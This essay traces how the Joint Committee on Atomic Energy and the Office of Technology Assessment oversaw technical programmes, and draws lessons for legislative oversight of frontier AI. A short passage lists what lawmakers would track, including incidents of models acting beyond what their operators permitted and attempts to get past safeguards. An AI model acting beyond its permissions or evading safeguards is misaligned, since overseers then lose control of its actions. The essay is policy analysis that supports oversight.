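# What Congress's oversight of atomic energy and technology assessment teaches about tracking frontier AI

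## Two congressional bodies and the problem they were built for

The United States Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to follow technologies most of its members had no training in. The Joint Committee, a panel of eighteen senators and representatives, oversaw the country's atomic weapons and nuclear power programmes from 1946 to 1977. OTA, a small agency that Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995, wrote technical studies for congressional committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, suggested a joint committee on intelligence patterned on the atomic one, and members of Congress have tried several times to bring OTA back. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies' unreleased successors) raises the same difficulty, since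 Congress again has to make law about a subject whose experts mostly work elsewhere.

### How Congress follows a technical subject

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees. An authorising committee writes the law that creates a programme and sets what it may do. The House and Senate appropriations committees then decide how much money the programme gets each year. The authorising stage is important for a technical agency because it lets a committee make officials explain the programme piece by piece.

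The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran American atomic programmes from 1946, began with a permanent authorisation, so it did not need a new one each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a history of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Congress began to require authorisation for new AEC construction in 1954 and in 1963 extended the requirement to everything the agency did. In a pamphlet about its own work, the Joint Committee (1974) credited the resulting hearings with giving other members of Congress facts they needed to vote on the agency's funding.

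Committee staffs have usually been small. A 1946 law limited each standing committee, except the appropriations committees, to four professional and six clerical employees. Members can also turn to Congress's non-partisan support agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004) audits and reviews federal programmes. The Congressional Research Service (CRS, formerly the Legislative Reference Service), part of the Library of Congress, does research for members and committees. The Congressional Budget Office, founded shortly after OTA, analyses budgets and costs.

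Members still learn much of what they know about a technology from witnesses at hearings, and the best-informed witnesses tend to be the officials who run a programme or the firms that stand to gain from it. OTA's first study arose from this problem. Drug manufacturers and government experts had given a Senate health subcommittee contradictory testimony about whether generic drugs were workable, and its chairman, Edward Kennedy, wanted someone else to settle the question.

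### The contest over atomic energy, 1945–46

During the Second World War almost nobody in Congress knew about the atomic bomb that Congress was paying for. The Manhattan Project, the Army's secret programme to build it, was funded with money hidden in other agencies' budgets. The four chairmen of the House and Senate committees on appropriations and on military affairs approved this funding. The scholars Green and Rosenthal, whose 1961 study the Congressional Research Service quotes throughout its written history, guessed that this informal joint committee, which had kept its secrets, influenced the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

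On 6 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy and recommend what to do about it. The Senate agreed without debate. The House never acted, because President Truman's allies there preferred to keep the subject in the existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the administration's own bill in early October. The War Department had drafted it, and it would have kept atomic energy under military influence, with a very powerful commission in charge. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified for the bill, telling the House that only government control could prevent misuse. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Lawrence,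 Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did not. These scientists had put up with military control of research during the war and now wanted to exchange scientific information freely again.

Senators disagreed about which committee should get the bill. Several worried that sending it to Military Affairs would make the world think atomic energy was only for war. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, won Vandenberg's support for a special committee, which the Senate created on 22 October 1945 with McMahon as chairman.

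The debate over that committee's size produced the clearest argument for a small overseer. Some senators wanted eighteen members. Vandenberg replied that the job called for concentration and speed, and that in a large committee there would be "a scattering of responsibility". Vandenberg also thought that the President and the military would more readily trust a small group with secrets. The Senate settled on eleven. (When Congress set up the permanent Joint Committee the next year it chose eighteen after all, nine from each chamber, so the argument for smallness survived only in a diluted form. Eighteen people for the whole of Congress was still far fewer than the membership of all the committees with some claim on the subject.)

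Meanwhile the White House cooled on the May-Johnson bill because it sharply limited the President's power to remove the commission's administrator and members, an issue that had little to do with the scientists' complaint. Truman privately withdrew his support. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement that put atomic energy under a civilian commission whose members the President could remove, and created a joint congressional committee to oversee it. Groves objected that the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. *The Manhattan Project* also records his concern that able people would not want to serve as full-time commissioners. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman pressed for sound legislation "with utmost speed".

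The Senate passed the McMahon bill on 1 June 1946. In July the House voted down an attempt to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee, then passed it by more than three to one. The House version gave the armed forces one seat on the commission, but Time reported that the House gave this up in the final negotiations with the Senate. The military kept a liaison committee that could take disagreements to the President. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

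Neither chamber spent much of this debate on the Joint Committee. Members argued instead about patents, private industry's access to the technology, and whether a civilian commission could keep secrets. McMahon did justify the committee on the record, saying Congress needed "the means of watching over" the new agency and changing its powers as circumstances changed. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described colleagues torn between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear of doing without it, which may explain why so many accepted a strong overseer without discussing it. Congress had not settled which chamber would supply the chairman or how the committee would send its bills to the floor. The Congressional Research Service concluded that personalities and circumstances, rather than a deliberate plan, made it one of the most powerful committees in American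 history. Copying the statute may therefore not produce the same result.

Sharing one committee made it easier for the two chambers to agree on legislation. Normally, separate House and Senate committees consider a bill, and a conference of members from both chambers then settles the differences. The Joint Committee sent the same bill and report to each chamber. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed a conference, and the conferees for those came from the Joint Committee.

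### Congress looks for its own advisers, 1963–72

Outside atomic energy, Congress had nothing comparable. Federal research spending grew quickly in the early 1960s, partly because President Kennedy had promised in 1961 to land a man on the moon, and committees were approving programmes they could not judge. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, admitted in 1963 to taking "a great deal on faith". That August Senator Edward Bartlett, an Alaska Democrat, introduced a bill to create a congressional Office of Science and Technology. Bartlett said the President had the whole scientific community for advice, while committees too often relied on the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. The bill never reached the floor.

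The House science committee gave the problem to a new subcommittee under Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. At its first hearings, in late 1963, Jerome Wiesner, the President's science adviser, told members that the executive branch's activities had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with them. A staff study the next year found no agreement on a remedy and recommended making better use of existing resources, including the National Academy of Sciences and a stronger Legislative Reference Service.

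Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995) traces the idea of "technology assessment" to Daddario's worry about pollution and other side effects of new technology. In 1970 he introduced a bill to create a mechanism for studying a technology's probable good and bad effects early enough to matter. The economist Larry Ruff testified that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Other critics called the idea "technology arrestment". The bill's sponsors responded by talking less about steering technology and more about providing information to Congress.

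Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican and the subcommittee's senior minority member, made that argument when the bill reached the House floor in February 1972, saying Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". H. R. Gross, an Iowa Republican known for frugality, called the proposal "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the General Accounting Office (GAO) could not hire a few people to do the job. Mosher had addressed that idea earlier in the debate, arguing that GAO examined things after the fact and that the Library of Congress's research service lacked the right competence and outlook for anticipating consequences.

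The last dispute was over who would control the office. Under the bill, its governing board would have four members of Congress, four members of the public appointed by the President, the heads of GAO and of the Library's research service, and the office's director. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted this as seven to four in the President's favour and offered an amendment to fill the board entirely with members of Congress. The House accepted it and passed the bill 256 to 118, with Democrats heavily in favour and Republicans almost evenly split. Negotiators from the two chambers then set the Technology Assessment Board at twelve members, six from each party and six from each chamber. President Nixon signed the law on 13 October 1972, and Daddario, who had left Congress by then, became the first director.

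Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, reports that many people saw its creation as part of Congress reasserting itself against Nixon. That can be only part of the explanation, because Bartlett and Miller were complaining in 1963, when a Democratic Congress faced a Democratic President. Kunkle's view that Congress mainly wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch, whoever ran it, fits the longer record better.

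### The two bodies compared

Joint Committee members were legislators with the power to write law, while OTA's analysts answered to legislators and could not recommend or enact policy. Most of the figures for OTA come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Office of Technology Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1946–1977 | 1972–1995; working in earnest from 1974 |
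| Members | 18: nine senators and nine representatives, at most five of each nine from one party | 12 members of Congress on the governing Board, equally from both parties and both chambers |
| Staff | About 20, plus officials on loan from agencies | Legal cap of 130 employees from fiscal 1978 and 143 from fiscal 1985, plus many contractors |
| Budget | No fixed sum in the 1946 Act; the committee could spend what it thought advisable | $2 million in fiscal 1974, rising to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 |
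| Powers | Sole jurisdiction over atomic energy bills; subpoena; a legal right to be kept informed by the AEC; from 1951, a chance to block some executive actions | Right to information from executive agencies; subpoena by majority vote of the Board; no power over legislation |
| Product | Bills, identical reports to both chambers, hearings | About 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other documents |
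| End | Abolished by Congress | Funding ended by Congress; the founding law remains in force |

The Joint Committee's twenty staff covered one industry and one main agency. OTA's larger staff had to cover any technology a committee chairman asked about, from missile defence to medicine, so its advantage in numbers is smaller than it looks.

### What there is to track in frontier AI, and who owns it

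A legislature following frontier AI would want to know what the models can do, especially whether they can help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or carry out AI research themselves. Developers and outside testers measure this with evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. The most important results concern models that are not yet on sale. The legislature would also want to hear about incidents, such as a model helping a criminal or doing something its operators had not permitted, including cases inside a company that no customer ever saw. It would want to know how well the safeguards (the filters, monitoring and security around the models) hold up against someone trying hard to get past them. Speed of development is harder to measure. Plausible measures include the computing power going into training, the gap between one model and the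 next, and the share of research that AI now does. A committee that heard only about finished models would learn of this progress late.

In 1946 the government owned the equivalent facts about atomic energy. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) title to all fissionable material in the country, the plutonium and enriched uranium needed for a bomb, and ownership of every plant able to produce it in significant quantity. The AEC also inherited the Manhattan Project's technical information. Inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons could not be patented, and inventors had to report them to the AEC. Important technical knowledge fell into a legal category called Restricted Data, which kept it secret unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm.

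Government ownership also gave Congress time. Before licensing any commercial use of atomic energy, the AEC had to estimate its social, political, economic and international effects in a report that went through the President to Congress, and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. The law thus required something like a technology assessment a quarter of a century before OTA. The government's hold loosened after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 turned policy towards civilian power and commercial reactors followed, but knowledge of the technology remained concentrated at the AEC.

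No single agency holds most of the information about frontier AI. Private companies train and own the models, along with the training methods, most of the internal test results and the records of what went wrong, and they largely decide when to release a model. Outsiders can study a model once it is on sale, and researchers publish a good deal, but outsiders learn little from either about the next model. The Joint Committee's right to information from a single agency covered nearly the whole subject. The same right applied to a federal AI office today would cover only what the companies had already given that office, so a legislature that wanted the rest would also have to require the companies to provide it.

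## The Joint Committee's legal right to be kept informed

The Joint Committee's right to information came from one sentence in section 15(b) of the 1946 Act, which required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The sentence did not list reportable events, set a deadline, allow exceptions or specify a penalty. But AEC officials had to volunteer information, so the committee could learn about problems it did not know to ask about.

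Section 15(b) also required the committee to make continuing studies of the AEC and required every bill mainly about atomic energy to be referred to the committee. Congress put these requirements into a law, whereas most committees exist only under their own chamber's rules. Herbert Jasper, who analysed the committee for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought the AEC might have ignored its duty to keep the committee informed if that duty had appeared only in a congressional resolution.

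### The powers Congress added

When Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, it also required the Defense Department to keep the Joint Committee informed of its work on atomic energy. All other agencies had to supply any information on their atomic work that the committee requested. This obligation was weaker because the committee had to know what to request, but it led to briefings from the State Department and the CIA.

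Congress also made the AEC wait before acting. From 1951 the AEC could not share secret atomic data with another country until the plan had lain before the Joint Committee for thirty days with Congress in session. Later laws applied the same device to other decisions. In its 1974 pamphlet the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy listed these among others:

| What the executive branch wanted to do | Days before the committee or Congress |
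|---|---|
| Make a civil atomic agreement with another country | 30 |
| Make a military atomic agreement with an ally (rule added in 1958) | 60, during which Congress could block it |
| Add a material to those the law controls as nuclear fuel or its raw material | 30 |
| Set a guaranteed price for plutonium from licensed reactors | 45 |
| Join a power company in a demonstration reactor that Congress had not already authorised | 45 |

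The committee usually held a hearing soon after a proposal arrived. It could also waive many of the waiting periods by written resolution, which gave officials who wanted to act quickly a reason to stay on good terms with the committee.

Only the military agreements in this list were subject to an explicit legislative veto. The two chambers could block one without passing a law, by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. For the other entries, the waiting period gave the committee time to object and, if necessary, to push a bill through Congress. The committee rarely needed a bill because the AEC usually gave way first.

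The Senate members of the committee held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners. John McCone, whom Eisenhower chose in 1958 to succeed Lewis Strauss as chairman, was approved only after giving assurances that he shared the committee's view of how the AEC should work. McCone later supported the committee's programmes even when this meant opposing the President's budget policy. The annual authorisation bill gave the committee further influence over the AEC, and from 1957 it used these bills to start projects the executive branch did not want.

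Together, these powers made it easier for AEC officials to consult the committee at the start. If an official was planning an agreement with a foreign government, for example, the committee would see the proposal at least thirty days before it took effect. The same eighteen members would later rewrite the AEC's spending bill, and half of them would question the next nominee for commissioner. Green and Rosenthal concluded that the committee got its way mostly by taking part in the executive branch's deliberations, and only occasionally by legislating.

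### The Fermi reactor, 1955–57

A dispute over a reactor in Michigan shows what happened when the AEC did not want to share information. In August 1955 the AEC accepted a proposal from Detroit Edison for a 100-megawatt reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, twenty-nine miles from Detroit. A group of companies called the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) would own it and name it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It would be a fast breeder, which makes new plutonium fuel as it runs. It would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The best evidence on fast breeders came from a very small one in Idaho, and in November 1955 part of its core melted during an experiment.

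The AEC sent the design to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. According to *The PRDC Controversy*, a history of the case, the panel wrote on 6 June 1956 that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". Members disagreed about how likely further experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard engineer who led the panel's work on fast reactors, said he was about 95 per cent confident that they would, and put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 per cent.

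The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the panel's conclusions, although the committee had a legal right to them. On 28 June Strauss, under attack from a House appropriations subcommittee for building reactors too slowly, said he would attend the Fermi reactor's groundbreaking on 8 August. The AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the panel's conclusions to the same subcommittee to argue for more research money. Murray then told Senator Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, about them. Anderson recalled that Murray feared the AEC would grant the permit anyway.

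Anderson formally demanded the report on 9 July. AEC officials had serious reasons for refusing. They thought that outside experts would be less frank if they were writing for Congress, and that one letter would mislead people without the discussions around it. Harold Price, who ran reactor licensing, said his own reading of the letter had changed after he talked to the panel's members.

On 13 July the AEC sent the report and asked the committee to treat it as "administratively confidential". The committee returned it the same day. Anderson argued that people living near reactors, and their state governments, were entitled to the facts. The AEC then explained that the committee was free to ignore its request for confidentiality. When the governor of Michigan asked for the report, the AEC refused.

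On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit, with Murray against. The majority reasoned that the company could build at its own risk, because it would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. They told the Joint Committee shortly before they told the public. Anderson called the AEC's procedure a "star chamber", but the AEC did not have to submit a construction permit to the committee for a waiting period, and the committee could not stop one. Anderson and Representative Chet Holifield of California instead encouraged the governor and the labour unions to intervene. Three unions filed petitions on 31 August, and the case went to the Supreme Court, which ruled for the AEC in 1961.

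The AEC released the panel's letter on 9 October 1956, four months after its date. By then a second dispute had started. David Toll, a lawyer on the Joint Committee's staff, was studying how the AEC licensed reactors and wanted the panel's reports on two other reactors. The AEC refused. It was also writing a rule to keep internal papers out of the public record, and its general counsel said the rule would cover the committee's requests too, unless the AEC made an exception. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, told AEC staff that the committee regarded their compliance "as a duty rather than a courtesy". The AEC handed over the reports after the panel's chairman telephoned its members and found them willing, but Strauss insisted that this set no precedent.

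In March 1957 Anderson introduced a bill to make the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards permanent and to require that its reports on reactor applications be published and a public hearing be held on each application. The AEC opposed it, but it badly wanted another bill, the Price-Anderson Act, which would protect companies from the cost of a large reactor accident. Anderson put his provisions into that bill. The AEC accepted them reluctantly, and Eisenhower signed the combined law on 2 September. On 5 November the Advisory Committee's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) assessed a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, under the amended Act.

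The Fermi reactor later received its operating licence. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, but no one was injured. Brooks had warned in 1956 that surprises in a new kind of reactor are often "matters of apparently trivial detail". The accident suggests that Congress had good reason to want to know about the panel's doubts, though it does not prove that the AEC was wrong to allow construction.

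### Strauss, Anderson and executive privilege

Besides heading his agency, Strauss advised Eisenhower on atomic energy. He believed he could not give the President confidential advice if he told Congress what he had said. In December 1955 a Senate antitrust subcommittee asked him about White House conversations over a cancelled contract with a private power company, and he declined to answer.

The Justice Department backed him in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Assertion of Executive Privilege by the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1956). Its lawyers concluded that the President could keep such conversations from any congressional committee. They wrote that no law required anyone to disclose information about executive functions once the President had decided against it, and that such a law would raise a serious constitutional question. They admitted that no court had ruled on the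 privilege in a congressional investigation.

Unlike the Joint Committee, the subcommittee had no special right to be informed. But if the lawyers were correct, even the Joint Committee's right ended wherever the President claimed the privilege. Strauss reasoned similarly when he called the safety panel's reports privileged communications within the executive branch. The AEC and the Joint Committee settled their disputes by bargaining, so they never got a ruling on whose legal argument was better.

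The committee also wrote to Eisenhower in July 1956, by unanimous vote, about an Attorney General's opinion on how the 1954 Act applied to cooperation agreements with other countries (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1956). The members accepted that the opinion might be right on a literal reading, but said Congress had not intended the result. Although they had been informed, they still had to ask the President to suspend the agreements while Congress considered the matter.

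Strauss's term ended on 30 June 1958, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1958) scheduled McCone's confirmation hearing for two days later. That October Eisenhower made Strauss secretary of commerce, an appointment that needed the Senate's approval. Anderson was not a member of the committee handling the nomination, but he testified against Strauss with a 42-page attack. Time's *The Strauss Affair* describes how he then sat behind one of the committee's senators and supplied questions. The committee still recommended confirming Strauss, according to the Congressional Record (1959), but the full Senate rejected him by 49 votes to 46 on 19 June 1959. He was the only cabinet nominee it rejected between 1925 and 1989.

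The defeat of Strauss's nomination was the most serious penalty anyone suffered for withholding information from the Joint Committee, but it had other causes too. The U.S. Senate's *Cabinet Nomination Defeated* attributes much of it to Strauss's condescension at the hearings and to the 1958 elections, which had given Democrats a large majority and a reason to pick fights before 1960. The defeat was also poorly targeted as a penalty, because it came three years after the Fermi dispute and concerned a different job.

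### How much the wording mattered

The legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed" did not by itself make the committee powerful. Green and Rosenthal found the committee fairly passive from 1947 to 1949, when the same words were in force. It became assertive late in 1949, and its sharpest conflicts with the executive branch came between 1955 and 1958.

Party politics explains part of this. From 1955 Democrats ran the committee while a Republican was President, and the Fermi reactor was also part of a quarrel over whether government or private companies should build power plants. But members of both parties voted for the letter to Eisenhower. Relations calmed after Strauss left, while Eisenhower was still in office and Democrats still controlled Congress, so personalities seem to have mattered a good deal.

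The committee's unity also helped it. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the new AEC chairman, reorganised the agency's staff without the committee's consent. Some committee members were annoyed and others admired her for it, and the reorganisation went ahead. Jasper observed that a chairman with enough support inside the AEC could win when the committee was divided.

When Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, it kept the duty to inform congressional committees. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions, the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep the committees that oversee them "fully and currently informed". Several committees now share this right, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that any of them has matched the Joint Committee's power over the executive branch.

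The House and Senate also used the phrase when they created their intelligence committees in the 1970s, and Congress later wrote a version of the duty into law. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the director of the CIA not to report them to Congress. The committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. So an agency can withhold information from a committee despite a legal duty to report it, if the President is willing to take the political risk. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

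The legal wording still helped the committee. In 1956 it gave Ramey and Anderson a claim that an ordinary committee did not have, and it let Murray argue that the Joint Committee deserved better treatment than the general public. AEC officials accepted that they had a duty to keep the committee informed but disputed whether it covered internal advice. The AEC finally released the safety reports because it needed a bill that only the Joint Committee could give it, so I think the committee's control over legislation mattered more than the legal wording.

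## Where each body got its technical expertise

A right to information helps only if the recipient can understand it. Even the AEC's head of reactor licensing had changed his reading of the safety panel's letter on the Fermi reactor after talking to the panel's members, and the senators who received the letter in 1956 had no experience licensing reactors.

"Technical expertise" includes knowing a subject, questioning experts about it, and testing their claims, and a legislature can have one of these abilities without the others. A committee lawyer who could never design a reactor may still question a physicist who can, and do it well, by noticing an evasive answer or finding another physicist who disagrees. Testing a claim means running the experiment or inspecting the equipment, which takes a laboratory or at least access to the building. Neither the Joint Committee nor OTA ever had a laboratory.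 Both learned to question experts, and the Joint Committee could sometimes get a claim tested by pressing the agency it oversaw.

### A small staff that could hire and borrow

The 1946 Act let the Joint Committee appoint whatever experts, consultants and technicians it thought necessary and set their pay, at a time when ordinary committees could have only four professionals. The committee could also use the people and facilities of government agencies, so it had officials on loan in addition to its own staff of about twenty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee kept all its staff in one pool and lent them to subcommittees for particular projects. They worked in three loose groups, for military, civil and legal matters. Senior members of both parties from each chamber had to approve every professional appointment.

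Several of the most influential staff were lawyers, so much of the committee's knowledge came from members who stayed a long time. Members did not have to give up another assignment to join, they could serve without limit, and few left. Chet Holifield joined in 1946 and was chairman by the early 1960s. In a closed session, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the committee had studied nuclear weapons in Europe "longer and more intensely than some of the advisors of the President" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). The claim was plausible, since presidential advisers changed with the President.

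The committee assembled outside panels on subjects beyond its staff's expertise. *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, which Ramey wrote as the committee's staff director, lists the members of two, one on reactor products and one on undersea warfare. They included the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and Harvey Brooks, who had already evaluated the Fermi reactor for the AEC. They also included executives of General Dynamics, Raytheon and Combustion Engineering, which did business in the fields the panels advised on. It would have been hard in the 1950s to find many people who understood reactors and had no stake in them.

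Hearings served some of the same purpose. In 1957, a subcommittee on radiation held hearings on fallout from weapons tests. The record filled three volumes, and that August the committee printed a summary for people who would not read them. It did the same in 1959 for hearings on the biological effects of nuclear war, and in 1960 for hearings on whether inspectors could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. These summaries were fairly similar to the studies OTA wrote two decades later.

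The committee also learned a lot by asking the same question of people who had no reason to agree. In hearings in 1956 and 1957 on how many nuclear weapons the country needed, Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that nothing justified a major expansion of the AEC's production plants. The heads of the Navy and the Air Force were satisfied with the numbers planned. General James Gavin put the Army's requirement at 151,000 weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield, and estimated that a single field army might fire 423 atomic warheads in one day of heavy fighting. Members could see without knowing any physics that at least one method of working out requirements was wrong. In 1959 the committee compared the AEC's fallout forecasts with a Defense Department report, which showed debris coming down from the stratosphere much faster than the AEC had predicted.

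All this depended on rival agencies having their own experts. When the AEC was the only source, as it was on weapons design, the committee had to find rival experts inside the AEC's own laboratories.

### Borden, McMahon and the hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American and British intelligence had expected. Within weeks a loose group of scientists and officials was pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of heavy forms of hydrogen. The group included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Lewis Strauss (then an ordinary AEC commissioner), Senator McMahon and William Borden, the Joint Committee's executive director. Borden was a young lawyer who had flown bombers in the war.

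That autumn, McMahon told the staff to study the hydrogen bomb and its implications for the international control of atomic weapons (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1950). The committee already knew the scientists on the other side of the argument. In April it had met with the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a panel led by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Borden told Oppenheimer in a letter that the meeting had been "highly successful" (cited in Brotherhood of the Bomb, *Notes for Chapter Eleven*).

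The panel met again on 29 and 30 October to consider the super, with eight members present. None would endorse a high-priority programme. In their report, General Advisory Committee (1949), the members gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They also warned that no experiment short of exploding one would add much confidence that a given design worked. Once a design did work, its power was limited only by what an aircraft could carry, because the bomb-makers could keep adding cheap deuterium.

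The rest of the report was about policy and morals. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, because using it would slaughter civilians on a vast scale. They thought the existing stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb well enough, and that renouncing the new weapon might help to limit war. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test that broke the pledge.

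McMahon replied to this line of argument in a long letter to Truman that November, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, after visiting the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and other AEC sites. He pointed out that the opponents called the super a wholly new kind of weapon but also said that ordinary bombs could match it, and he asked why they singled it out if it could do no more than existing bombs. He calculated that it would take about 23 atomic bombs to replace one super that destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 to replace one that destroyed 1,000. The opponents also objected that only Moscow and Leningrad were big enough to be worth a super, and he responded by listing other targets, including fleets, oil fields and airfields scattered around a city. He also saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did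 the same damage.

None of those points required training in physics, and some were good. The General Advisory Committee had mixed technical findings with judgements about deterrence and world opinion. Its members had no special authority on either subject, so McMahon was entitled to answer them as an equal.

McMahon's case was weaker on the physics. He told Truman that scientists had been doing calculations since 1942 and had found no reason to expect failure. Success seemed "highly probable", perhaps by early 1952. He called this "my information" and did not name a source. In 1950 new calculations showed that the design everyone had in mind would probably fizzle. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in early 1951, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952. McMahon's date was less than a year off, but only because of a design that nobody had thought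 of when he made the prediction. The panel's forecast, better than even odds within five years, was also right. McMahon did better than the panel on the Soviet Union. The panel's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have such a weapon within ten years, but the Soviets exploded a bomb with fusion fuel in it in August 1953.

Truman made the decision on 31 January 1950, when he told the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible (Truman 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). He left the AEC and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work together, and said he was acting on a report from a special committee of the National Security Council. A political scientist quoted by the Congressional Research Service wrote that observers had credited the Joint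 Committee with the decision. That seems too generous, because many other people were pushing the same way, but the committee gave the bomb's supporters a powerful sponsor outside the executive branch.

The episode also shows a weakness in borrowing experts. Borden and McMahon had no neutral adviser to tell them how good Teller's calculations were. They had scientists who wanted the bomb and scientists who did not, and they believed the ones who wanted it. According to the General Advisory Committee itself, better questioning could not have settled the matter, because only a test could.

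### Inspecting American weapons in Europe, 1960

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons in peacetime. By 1960 the armed forces had placed many of them with allied units in Europe, some attached to allied missiles or aircraft that had to be ready within minutes. Under the "two-key" system for Thor and Jupiter missiles, an American officer and a host-country officer each held a key, and a launch needed both keys. Ramey complained that the Joint Committee learned of this arrangement officially only when it asked.

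Early in 1960 the committee and the executive branch disagreed about when the United States gave up sole custody of a bomb carried by an allied aircraft. Senator Anderson thought it happened when the bomb was loaded, and Holifield thought it happened at takeoff. The State and Defense departments thought the United States kept sole custody even after takeoff, provided the aircraft took off under agreed rules. No one on the committee had yet seen how the arrangement worked on a runway.

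In November and December 1960 Holifield and four colleagues visited fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with an AEC commissioner and Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Agnew told the story of the trip for years afterwards, including in a film about weapons safety that the Sandia weapons laboratory completed in 2010. The National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* describes the film. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* recounts the version Agnew told at a conference, in which a German or Turkish aircraft stood ready for take-off with live nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The exact details are hazy, according to the post.

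Holifield's account, two years after the trip, is drier and agrees on the main point. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy session of September 1962 that the United States had technical custody but "very little real custody". The members worried about sabotage, and about what he called a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers of an unstable ally seized the weapons. Agnew suggested an electronic device on each weapon, with a master control in American hands. When the members got home they took the idea to the AEC, whose laboratories began work on it at once. (Earlier in the same session Holifield said that the committee had asked Agnew and another weapons scientist, John Foster, to look into such devices during 1960, so the idea may be older than the trip.)

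The subcommittee sent its report to the new President, John F. Kennedy, in early 1961. The next year, Kennedy ordered the devices, which became known as permissive action links. A weapon with a link will not work until someone enters the right code. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists his June 1962 memorandum on links for NATO weapons, and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority.

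By September 1962 the committee was complaining that the administration had gone too far. The executive branch wanted $23.3 million to develop and produce the devices, and Holifield objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships, since no ally could reach those weapons. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed. He feared that if an enemy destroyed a headquarters, American units might be unable to use their weapons. The committee had learned of a real danger in Europe from the inspection, but how much delay to accept for the sake of safety was still a matter of judgement.

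On the trip, the members also found a problem that took no scientific expertise to spot. At one base the Americans relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris. The members recommended a private short-wave network, and in 1962 Lemnitzer reported a large effort to improve communications.

This was the closest the Joint Committee came to testing a claim itself. The members had the standing to get onto the bases, and Agnew knew what an engineer could build. He worked at an AEC laboratory, and the committee could bring him because the law let it borrow people. Asking the Defense Department for a written description of its custody procedures would have been far less useful.

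### How OTA put together an assessment

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 barred OTA from operating laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. From fiscal 1985, Congress also capped its staff at 143 people, who had to cover every technology a committee might ask about. OTA therefore worked mostly by collecting and checking what other people knew.

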